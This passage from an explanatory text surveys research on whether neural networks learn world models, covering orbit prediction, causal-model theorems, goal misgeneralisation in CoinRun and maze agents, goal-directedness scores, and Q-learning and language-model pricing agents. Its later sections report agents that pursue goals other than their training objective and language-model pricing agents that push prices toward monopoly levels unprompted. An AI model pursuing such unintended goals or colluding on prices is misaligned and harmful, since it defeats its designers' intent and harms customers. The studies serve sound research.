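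The individual formulas mean little, since symbolic regression returns its best attempt even when no simple formula fits. The stronger evidence against the network is that no single law described its predictions. A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the network could infer almost nothing about that mass from positions alone. But the researchers had included two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data, which made the task possible. Within each system, only the distance still varied, so the network needed only to apply 1/r².

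### Why the law was unnecessary

The simulation left out the pull between planets, so every orbit in the training data was an ellipse. Anyone who knows an orbit's size, elongation and orientation, and how fast the planet travels along it, can predict positions indefinitely without calculating any forces.

The force matters when something disturbs the orbit. If a passing object knocks a planet onto a new course, Newton's law still predicts the planet's path from its new velocity, but the old ellipse no longer does. The training data contained no such interventions, so a network could score almost perfectly whether or not it had learned the law, and the score could not show whether it had.

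Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn little more than their training task requires. Vafa and colleagues trained several networks on records of games, and more than 99% of the moves the networks predicted were legal. The researchers then fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board from the list of moves. The reconstructed boards often had pieces of the wrong colour but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real boards.

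This partial knowledge was still useful. When the researchers fine-tuned a transformer to judge which colour had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time if it had first trained on game records, and 75.4% if it had not. It would therefore be too strong to say that the Othello networks had no world model. The probe can also only compare a network with a world model that somebody has thought of, so a poor result for Newton's state does not show what the orbit network used.

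### Three changes to the design

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the task. They made three changes, none of which involved a larger network.

The first change concerned the bins. A network starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so the lists for neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for distant ones, and it has to learn the order of all 7,000 bins from data. Liu and colleagues examined the original network with a linear probe, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal values. The probe recovered the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. With positions this imprecise, a network will struggle to work out distances, let alone forces.

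Further experiments on simple waves showed how the quality of the map depends on the number of training tokens, D, and the number of bins, V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33)

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires more than twice as much data to keep the map equally good. Giving the network more than about eight numbers for each bin barely helped. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by dropping the bins and supplying the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

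That created a new problem, because a network predicting many steps ahead works from its own earlier predictions, and small errors grow. Simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every training set size tested.

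The network now predicted well and had an accurate map, but its internal values matched ellipses better than forces. The third change shortened its context window, the number of past positions it can use. The table shows how well linear probes recovered the force and the shape of the ellipse.

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
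| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Newton's law explains the difference. It gives a planet's acceleration, which links three successive positions. For a short time step Δt and a sun of mass M:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. For a network given only two positions, the simplest way to predict the next one is to calculate that pull. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Using many positions also averages out the noise in each one, and the long-window network predicted more accurately. Choosing between the two networks by accuracy would therefore favor the one that represents the force less precisely.

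The structure the network learned thus depended on how it received its data and how much of the past its input covered. Vafa and colleagues had trained a far larger network than the wave experiments needed, on 20 billion tokens, but it did not learn a good map of space. As far as the tests showed, this original network had not learned the law of gravity either, so its complexity was not hiding the law, and a complete account of its workings would not have revealed it.

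There are three reasons not to call the short-window network a physicist. A linear probe can read the force from the network's internal values, but this doesn't show that the network uses the force to predict. Every sun in this data had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position and was much easier to learn than Newton's full law. Finally, Liu and colleagues chose a window of two because they already knew that the law links three successive positions. Researchers who don't know the laws of the system they are studying could not choose the window this way.

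If the short-window network uses the force, it should recover quickly after a planet is knocked off course, because it needs only two positions on the new path. The long-window network would keep mixing old positions with new ones for almost 100 steps. Liu and colleagues speculate that mechanistic models will have this kind of advantage in unfamiliar situations.

### When low regret requires a causal model

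The orbit network never had to deal with an intervention. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that makes good decisions under every intervention in a large set must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

The shop from the earlier pricing example shows how the proof works. It sells out in 60% of weeks if the owner fixes the low price, but in only 53% of the low-price weeks in its records. Suppose an experimenter tells an agent that next week the owner will fix the low price with probability q and otherwise close the shop, then asks it to guess whether the shop will sell out. The chance of a sell-out is 0.6q, so the best guess changes from "no" to "yes" when q passes 83%. An agent that relied on the records would not switch until about 95%, and would choose the less likely outcome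 in between.

The experimenter can also reason backwards. If the agent switches at 83%, then P(sell-out | do(low price)) is 0.5 divided by 0.83, or about 0.6. The experimenter can therefore calculate a causal probability from the point at which the agent's yes-or-no answer changes. Richens and Everitt showed that an experimenter who asks enough questions of this kind can recover the whole network of causes that affect the agent's success.

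In symbols, let π_σ be the agent's policy, its rule for making decisions, after a change σ in the environment. Let π*_σ be the best possible policy after that change, and U the agent's payoff. The agent's regret is the amount by which its average payoff falls short of the best possible. The theorem requires that regret never exceeds δ:

E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ for every σ

It then follows that the policies determine an estimate P′ of every causal probability, with a limited error:

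|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

The error limit γ(δ) is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. An imperfect agent may have missed some weak causes altogether. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must do well under every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, and someone has to tell it what has changed. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, which rules out trivial tasks. The agent's decisions must not influence the environment, just as a guess about the shop does not change the shop. The theorem also fails in some finely balanced environments, but Richens and Everitt show that these are vanishingly rare.

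The orbit experiments are consistent with this theorem. Vafa's network performed well in one kind of environment without interventions, so the theorem does not imply that it had learned causes, and the same is true of the pneumonia models. Richens and Everitt contrast such cases with a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To keep judging risks well without retraining, the doctor must know roughly what that treatment does.

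### Agents that pursue many goals

A second theorem concerns agents that face new goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that can complete sequences of up to n subgoals, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They proved that such an agent's policy contains an estimate P̂ of the probability P that an action a in state s leads to state s′, with an error of at most:

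|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof again relies on a choice between two goals. The experimenter asks the agent to try the same action many times and lets it aim for either "at most k successes" or "more than k". The agent's first move shows which goal it has chosen. The value of k at which it switches goals is close to the expected number of successes, which gives an estimate of P. For an event with a probability of one half and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 if the agent can manage 11 subgoals, and at most 0.07 if it can manage 101.

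Agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be perfect without having learned anything about these probabilities.

The second theorem also guarantees less causal knowledge than the first. If two things change together at each step, an agent can achieve every goal in that environment without knowing which of them causes the other. It only needs to know what follows from its own actions. This gap in its knowledge matters once somebody else intervenes on one of the two.

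Later work has relaxed several of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the second theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and, when δ is below one half, to agents that choose partly at random. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the first theorem in 2025 to agents whose decisions affect their environment, as Yamin, Deka and colleagues note in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026).

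Yamin and colleagues dropped the assumption that someone tells the agent what has changed. They proved that if two environments require different actions in the same situation, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories in each. They tested this with a simulated corridor that ends in a fork. In half the trials they swapped the up and down controls, and the agent had to find this out by trying. An agent without memory reached its goal 19% of the time, while one that remembered its last few moves succeeded 88% of the time. When the agents with memory first arrived at the fork, the researchers could not tell from the agents' internal values whether the controls were swapped. After the agents had tried one branch and come back, the researchers could tell at least 97% of the time.

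### A causal model need not be readable

Richens and Everitt draw an optimistic conclusion for interpretability. They write that from a sufficiently capable and robust controller "we can always extract an interpretable causal model" of the system it controls. If so, people could learn most about causes from the most capable systems, which is nearly the opposite of the general argument.

This extraction may not be feasible in practice. The experimenter must already know the relevant variables and query the agent about mixtures of interventions on all of them. Richens and Everitt did this in simulations with two variables. It is hard to imagine doing it for Lucie's 100,000 inputs, and the resulting map of causes could be as hard to understand as the network. Richens and colleagues recovered a model that was accurate on average even though their agents failed completely at some goals, which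 violates their theorem's assumptions. However, their environment was small, with 20 states and five actions.

The theorems also concern the information in an agent's policy, not how the agent works. An enormous table listing the right decision for every possible change would satisfy Richens and Everitt's conditions, although it has no separate part that anyone would call a model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows only that a policy encodes a world model, and does not show that the agent uses it to plan. Even if Lucie's bank could extract such a model from its network and learn what causes default, it would still not know why the network refused her.

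Both extraction methods require the experimenter to know the agent's goal. The shop's 60% follows from the agent's switching point only if the agent wants to guess correctly.

### Frontier models in invented worlds

The orbit networks were trained only on coordinates, so they are weak evidence about current language models, whose training data describes Newton's law many times. A better test for language models is a world whose laws are in no textbook. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven frontier models in 22 simulated worlds with altered physics, such as a different law of gravity or invisible particles that resemble dark matter. The models had to design experiments to discover the laws of motion. The strongest passed half of the worlds, so they can discover some laws they could not look up, but they consistently failed where they had to uncover something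 hidden.

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasting with predicting the effects of interventions. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, read reports on a game of Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations trade, expand and fight, and forecast how it would continue. The researchers then altered a saved game, for example by changing a civilisation's treasury, and asked the models for new forecasts. They ran the game with and without the change to find its real effect. A model scores 1 for predicting the effects exactly and 0 for predicting no effect. Because the game involves chance, the researchers estimated that the highest achievable score was about 0.39.

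All eleven models scored below zero in the main setting. Claude Opus 5 came closest, at −0.08, and nine others scored near or below −0.3. Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but they misjudged its size and changed their forecasts about as much for placebo edits, which made no real difference, as for real ones. GLM-5.3 forecast quantities best in undisturbed games but scored −0.25 on interventions. Li and colleagues describe the models as "competent trend extrapolators but weak causal simulators".

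Part of the weakness came from not knowing the game. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools and a manual with the game's rules and patterns from other games, its score rose from −0.60 to +0.13. The model could use a causal account when given one, whereas the orbit network had none to work with. Both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also ran at medium reasoning effort to limit costs.

The researchers then had four of the models advise a computer player, and compared the results with those of plans the player had revised by itself. Kimi K3 was the best of the four at forecasting undisturbed games but gave the worst advice, which lowered the player's score by an estimated 0.66 points. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised it by 1.40 and 1.28 points. The comparison covers only 36 games.

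## Game-playing agents and goals that training does not settle

Richens and his colleagues could extract causal knowledge from an agent only because they knew its goal. Experiments with a simple video game showed that an agent can succeed throughout training and still learn a goal that differs from its training objective, so success in training is not enough to establish what an agent's goal is.

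### A coin at the end of every level

Cobbe and colleagues introduced the game CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to a coin at the far right. The character dies if it hits an obstacle. The only reward comes from collecting the coin, which also ends the level. Agents learn to play by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

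In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained a game-playing agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, until it reliably reached the coin. They then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, picking up the coin only if it happened to run into it. Researchers now call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than its training objective.

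Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A trivial program that chose at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive rather than from seeking the coin. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin visible behind the agent.

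A small change to the training levels makes a large difference. Koch and colleagues trained additional agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The agents ran past the coin less often as this percentage rose, and judging from the researchers' graph, even 2% cut these failures by about two-thirds. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the original result and found that the agent learned to collect coins anywhere when training spread them over just the rightmost fifth of each level.

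### Two rewards with the same training record

Let R be a reward of 1 for getting the coin, and R′ a reward of 1 for reaching the end of the level. The table shows what three ways of playing would earn under each.

| Behaviour | Coin at the end | Coin halfway along |
|---|---|---|
| Goes for the coin | R = 1, R′ = 1 | R = 1, R′ = 0 |
| Runs past everything to the end | R = 1, R′ = 1 | R = 0, R′ = 1 |
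| Hits an obstacle first | R = 0, R′ = 0 | R = 0, R′ = 0 |

The agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end. If the researchers had rewarded it for reaching the end instead, it would have received the same rewards at the same moments. Starting from the same random weights and playing the same levels, it would have become exactly the same network. The objective therefore cannot explain why the agent runs past the coin. Armstrong and colleagues write the general condition like this, where π is the agent's policy and π^R is the best policy for reward R:

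Training levels: π ≈ π^R ≈ π^R′

New levels: π ≈ π^R′, but π is not close to π^R

When training is consistent with more than one goal, the agent's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Koch and colleagues suspect that this bias favoured running right because running right is such a simple pattern of action.

The ambiguity came from the levels, in which seeking the coin looked the same as pursuing another goal. The designers rewarded exactly what they wanted, whereas the hospital score used cost as a poor proxy for need. Complexity was not the cause either, because someone who watched the trivial three-move program on the original levels could not tell whether it was seeking the coin. Koch and colleagues even suggest that a larger network may be less likely to misgeneralise when the true reward is hard to predict.

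Even "reach the end" describes this agent only roughly. One output of its network, the actor, chooses moves, and the other, the critic, estimates future reward and helps to train the actor. In a later version of their paper, the researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, yet the actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times the agent reached it. The actor's behaviour fits the goal of moving right, while the critic's estimates fit the goal of reaching the wall.

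### The same training, a different preference

Some learned goals depend on chance. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in small mazes. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. Their training differed only in the random seed, a number that determined their starting weights and the mazes they saw. The researchers then gave them a choice between a line of another colour and a yellow gem.

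When the line was red, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem, as if colour mattered more than shape. When the line was green, many chose it and others still chose the gem. Most agents remained competent. A trained agent typically reached an object in 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced the split to the way computers store images. A network receives a picture as separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid and earn the same reward. On a plain black background, about half the agents preferred a red line and about half a green one. Their preference between these lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the choice of grid was probably not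 the whole explanation.

Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable, and such rare exceptions are harder to find. Lenders face a similar problem when equally accurate models refuse the same borrower for different reasons, but here the agents differ in what they pursue. A developer who carefully tests one agent and then retrains it with a new random seed may have to repeat the tests.

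### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Its basic difficulty is that many different rewards can make the same observed policy optimal, as Ng and Russell explained in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In the extreme case, the reward is always zero, and every policy is optimal because all policies score the same. They suggested choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from worse ones. This rules out the zero reward but does not help choose between R and R′ on the original CoinRun levels, where both give every policy the same score.

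*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes two familiar kinds of ambiguity and adds a third. The first is harmless because doubling every reward leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Observers can resolve the second, the CoinRun kind, by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. The third arises when observers don't know how rational the agent is, and more environments may not resolve it.

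Armstrong and Mindermann separate an agent's reward, R, from its planner, p, the procedure that turns a reward into a policy. Observers see only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Suppose an agent always moves right, and let R_π be a reward of 1 for moving right and 0 for any other move. At least three explanations fit:

- A rational planner chooses the move with the highest reward under R_π, which is right.
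- An anti-rational planner chooses the move with the lowest reward under −R_π. Moving right scores −1 and every other move scores 0, so it also moves right.
- An indifferent planner moves right whatever the reward is, and its reward is 0 for everything.

These agents would behave identically in every level anyone could build, so moving the coin would not tell them apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation would not select a realistic account of a person's preferences and biases. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The anti-rational explanation is slightly longer than the rational one, because it only reverses two signs. The indifferent explanation does little more than restate the policy, so it is close to the shortest possible. A realistic account would be longer than either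 the indifferent explanation or a rational planner paired with a reward for whatever the person does. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

This ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting an agent, because the three explanations predict the same moves. It does matter to anyone who wants to help or blame the agent. A nurse who gives a patient a fatal dose may have meant to kill him or may have made a mistake while trying to heal him, and the dose alone does not show which. People usually assume that others are fairly competent, then look for evidence of a motive. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that people cannot derive them from observation alone.

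### Narrowing the choice

Researchers often assume that an agent is roughly rational but sometimes makes random mistakes. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied a mathematical version of this assumption, in which the agent balances its reward against keeping its actions varied. They showed that an observer can resolve the ambiguity about the agent's reward by seeing it pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, which determine how much less a later reward counts. Moving the coin in CoinRun is a simple way to change the environment.

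Developers can also change how they choose training levels. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 2% of levels, and an agent that always runs to the end misses it in those levels. The agent loses only 2% of the available reward on average, so training that aims for a nearly optimal average may not correct this behaviour. Training would focus on those 2% if it concentrated on the levels with the highest regret, which is the gap between the agent's reward and that of the best possible policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, although they did not always find the policies that the theory requires.

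Armstrong and colleagues tried asking a person which goal the agent should pursue. Their company's proprietary software compared images from new levels with images from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the end of the level. Because the software had reduced the possible goals to two, the person needed to supply only one bit of information, by picking one of two pictures. After further training on the new levels with the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of the two rewards without a person's answer.

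All these methods require a person or program to find situations in which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. It would be useful to know in advance which goal an agent will pursue in a new setting. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict this from an agent's training history, but only for toy agents that learn to reach one or two objects.

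### A language model in a maze

Another approach is to look inside the system for a map or a plan. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined this with behavioural tests of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave the model a grid written in symbols, showing walls, its own position and a goal square. They told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. They generated 300 grids, ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from fully open to maze-like, and ran the model ten times on each.

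The model chose optimal moves 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model achieved the intermediate goal of fetching the key and reached the final goal in every run.

When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and only one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained how keys and doors work. In an earlier experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where keys were scarce and rewarded it only for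 opening chests. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

To find out what the language model represented internally, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal values. A linear probe was right for 39% of squares on 11 × 11 grids, but a small neural network was right for about 76%. The decoded maps were blurry, especially for walls, but on average they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Accuracy was 75% before the model wrote out its reasoning and 60% afterwards.

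The researchers then checked the model's moves against its decoded maps. If a move was wrong on the real grid but right on the decoded map, the model might have been pursuing the goal with an inaccurate internal map. The table gives the results for three wall densities.

| Wall density | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that the decoded map would justify |
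|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves would have been correct on the decoded maps. Behavioural tests alone would have counted all of these as failures, without showing whether the model had a poor map or pursued the goal weakly. But some matches would occur by chance. In an open area, two of the four possible moves usually lead towards the goal, so about half of the wrong moves would be correct on a map with the goal in a random place. In a maze, usually only one move is right, so the share would be about a quarter. The results are better than chance, but by a much smaller margin in mazes. The real grid also matched the model's moves slightly better than the decoded maps did in nearly every condition, which the researchers attribute to the maps being blurry.

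Another set of probes tried to predict the model's next ten moves together. They predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time using internal values from after the reasoning, compared with 41.5% using values from before it. They got the first five moves all right at most 7.3% of the time, using values from before the reasoning. Random guessing would do so 0.1% of the time, but that is easy to beat because routes often continue in a straight line. The model seems to have had at least a rough plan, and reasoning made the next move easier to predict from its internal values but later moves harder.

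The probes could read the maps and plans from the model's internal values, but this doesn't show that the model used them to choose its moves. The probes of the orbit network had the same limit, since they didn't show that the network used the force. To test whether the model used the maps and plans, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its internal values with values from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. If the model relied on the replaced values, its move should have changed. Replacing the values in a single layer changed none of 456 moves, even at the points in the text where the probes had read the maps and plans.

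Replacing the values in all the layers at once did change the moves. But replacing them for the grid's symbols is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so it does not show which internal values matter. Arghal and colleagues think the information may be spread across layers. If so, complexity is an obstacle here, unlike in CoinRun, though it obscures only how the model pursues a goal that the researchers wrote into the prompt.

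### Scoring goal-directedness

Dennett's intentional stance offers a way to turn the question into a number: ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call their version *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It starts with a candidate utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome, and considers agents that pursue U with different degrees of competence. For a single decision, such an agent chooses action d in situation s with a probability proportional to

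exp(β · E[U | d, s])

When β is zero the agent acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. The score of a policy π shows how much better the best-fitting of these agents predicts its actions than random guessing does:

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

Here π_β is the policy of an agent with competence β, and n is the number of possible actions.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese on its left or right, and set U to 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting agent also does so 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets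 the maximum score, 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because β can be negative. MEG therefore measures how strongly behaviour depends on the cheese but does not distinguish pursuit from avoidance, although MacDermott and colleagues note that a sign could be added.

Whether the score distinguishes two goals depends on the situations in which someone observes the agent. Suppose an agent in a simplified CoinRun always goes right at a fork. If the coin is always on the right, "get the coin" and "go right" both score 0.69. If the coin is equally often on either side, "go right" still scores 0.69 but "get the coin" scores 0, because knowing where the coin is does not help predict the agent's move. The agent's policy is the same in both cases.

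The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If U can reward the actions themselves, every agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, because its goal could be to do what it does. MacDermott and colleagues point out that scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore reveal little. If the observer leaves out the outcome that an agent pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

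Rajcic and Søgaard conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and researchers should also study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. They are right that a score depends on the candidate goals and test situations as well as the system, but once these are fixed, it does not depend on who measures it. Anyone who compares "get the coin" with "go right" and tests the agent with the coin on each side of the fork will get the same two numbers. It is harder to know which candidate goals to include. Someone who tested the agents in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes only for a preference between yellow things and lines would not have thought to include "whatever shows up in the green grid".

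## Pricing agents that keep prices high without an agreement

Researchers had to guess what the agents in the mazes were pursuing, but a company that lets software set its prices knows the objective is profit, because the company chose it. The software's strategy can still be unclear. When two sellers' programs both charge high prices, each may be ready to punish the other for a price cut, or neither may have learned that a cut would increase its profit. Customers pay the same in both cases, but economists call only the first collusion. Competition law may not apply to either if no person agreed to anything.

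### The temptation to undercut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a simulated market that many later experiments have copied. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In every round both set a price at the same moment, and customers buy one of the products or nothing. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

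q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

and earns (p₁ − 1) · q₁. At the competitive price, neither firm could earn more in that round by changing its own price alone. At the monopoly price, the two firms together earn as much as possible. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, puts the first at 1.473 and the second at 1.925. The formula gives these profits per round:

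| First firm's price | Second firm's price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1.66 | 1.93 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Both firms earn more at the monopoly price than at the competitive price, but each can earn even more by undercutting the other. A firm that understands this will hold its price at 1.93 only if it expects to lose more later from a cut than it gains now, for example because the rival would respond with several rounds of low prices. Calvano and colleagues therefore count high prices as collusion only when a scheme of rewards and punishments makes undercutting unprofitable.

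### A table that learns to punish

Their pricing programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, which works like this:

1. The program keeps a table with one number for each combination of a situation and a price. The situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations, so the table has 3,375 numbers. Each one estimates the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation.
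2. In each round the program either charges the price with the highest number or tries one at random. It experiments constantly at first and then less and less.
3. After the round, it adjusts the number for the price it charged:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [ profit + δ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the situation, a the price, and s′ the situation that follows. The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and δ, which was 0.95, sets how much the future counts. Because of the last term, a price cut that triggers retaliation from the rival ends up with a low estimate even if it brought in money at the time.

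Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate. With two firms, their profits over 1,000 sessions ended up on average 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The average was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program lowered its price to about 1.54 in the next round, whatever the size of the cut. In most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The cut lost money in more than 95% of cases, and typically cost the program that made it 3% to 4% of its discounted profit. When the researchers reduced δ to 0.35, so that later punishment hardly mattered, the profit gain fell to 16%. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a price cut, also priced close to the competitive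 level.

Each program's table of 3,375 numbers is tiny compared with Lucie's network, and anyone can look up what the program would do in each of the 225 situations. But the tables differed so much from session to session that averaging them showed no recognisable pattern. Calvano and colleagues learned what the strategies had in common mainly by intervening and watching what happened next, which was a quicker way to understand the programs than reading their tables.

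### The same market with language models

Q-learning is too slow to worry many regulators, because the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, updated August 2026) reports that language models need no such training, and that companies including Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have begun to use generative AI for pricing.

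The researchers put two GPT-4 agents into Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 rounds at a time. Each agent saw the prices of the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous round. Its instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion or retaliation. One version of the prompt added that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other added that charging less than the competitor usually leads to more sales. They ran each version 21 times.

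Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts. They were higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the two firms' combined profit came close to the monopoly maximum. Agents with the first prompt also answered, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more, so the second prompt did not supply missing knowledge. The pattern also appeared with GPT-5.2. Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same difference between the prompts but lower prices. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price and only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was below the competitive price.

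Fish and colleagues looked for evidence of punishment in the agents' written plans and in their prices. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the simulation continue. The agent then charged substantially more. This counterfactual test shows that the plan affects the price. It is weaker evidence that the agent expected its rival to retaliate, because the inserted sentences also included explicit instructions to avoid steep cuts or constant undercutting.

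The prices themselves came closer to showing punishment. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depended on both firms' prices in the previous round. They found that it tended to fall after the rival's price fell, and that the effect faded over several rounds. But Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that this also happens between firms that care only about the current round, because the most profitable reply to a rival's lower price is usually to charge a little less too. In this market, such a firm lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit its rival cuts. They instructed one language model to consider only current profit, and its prices produced the same kind of statistical pattern.

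### High prices by mistake

Punishment is hard to establish, and there are several ways to reach a high price without it.

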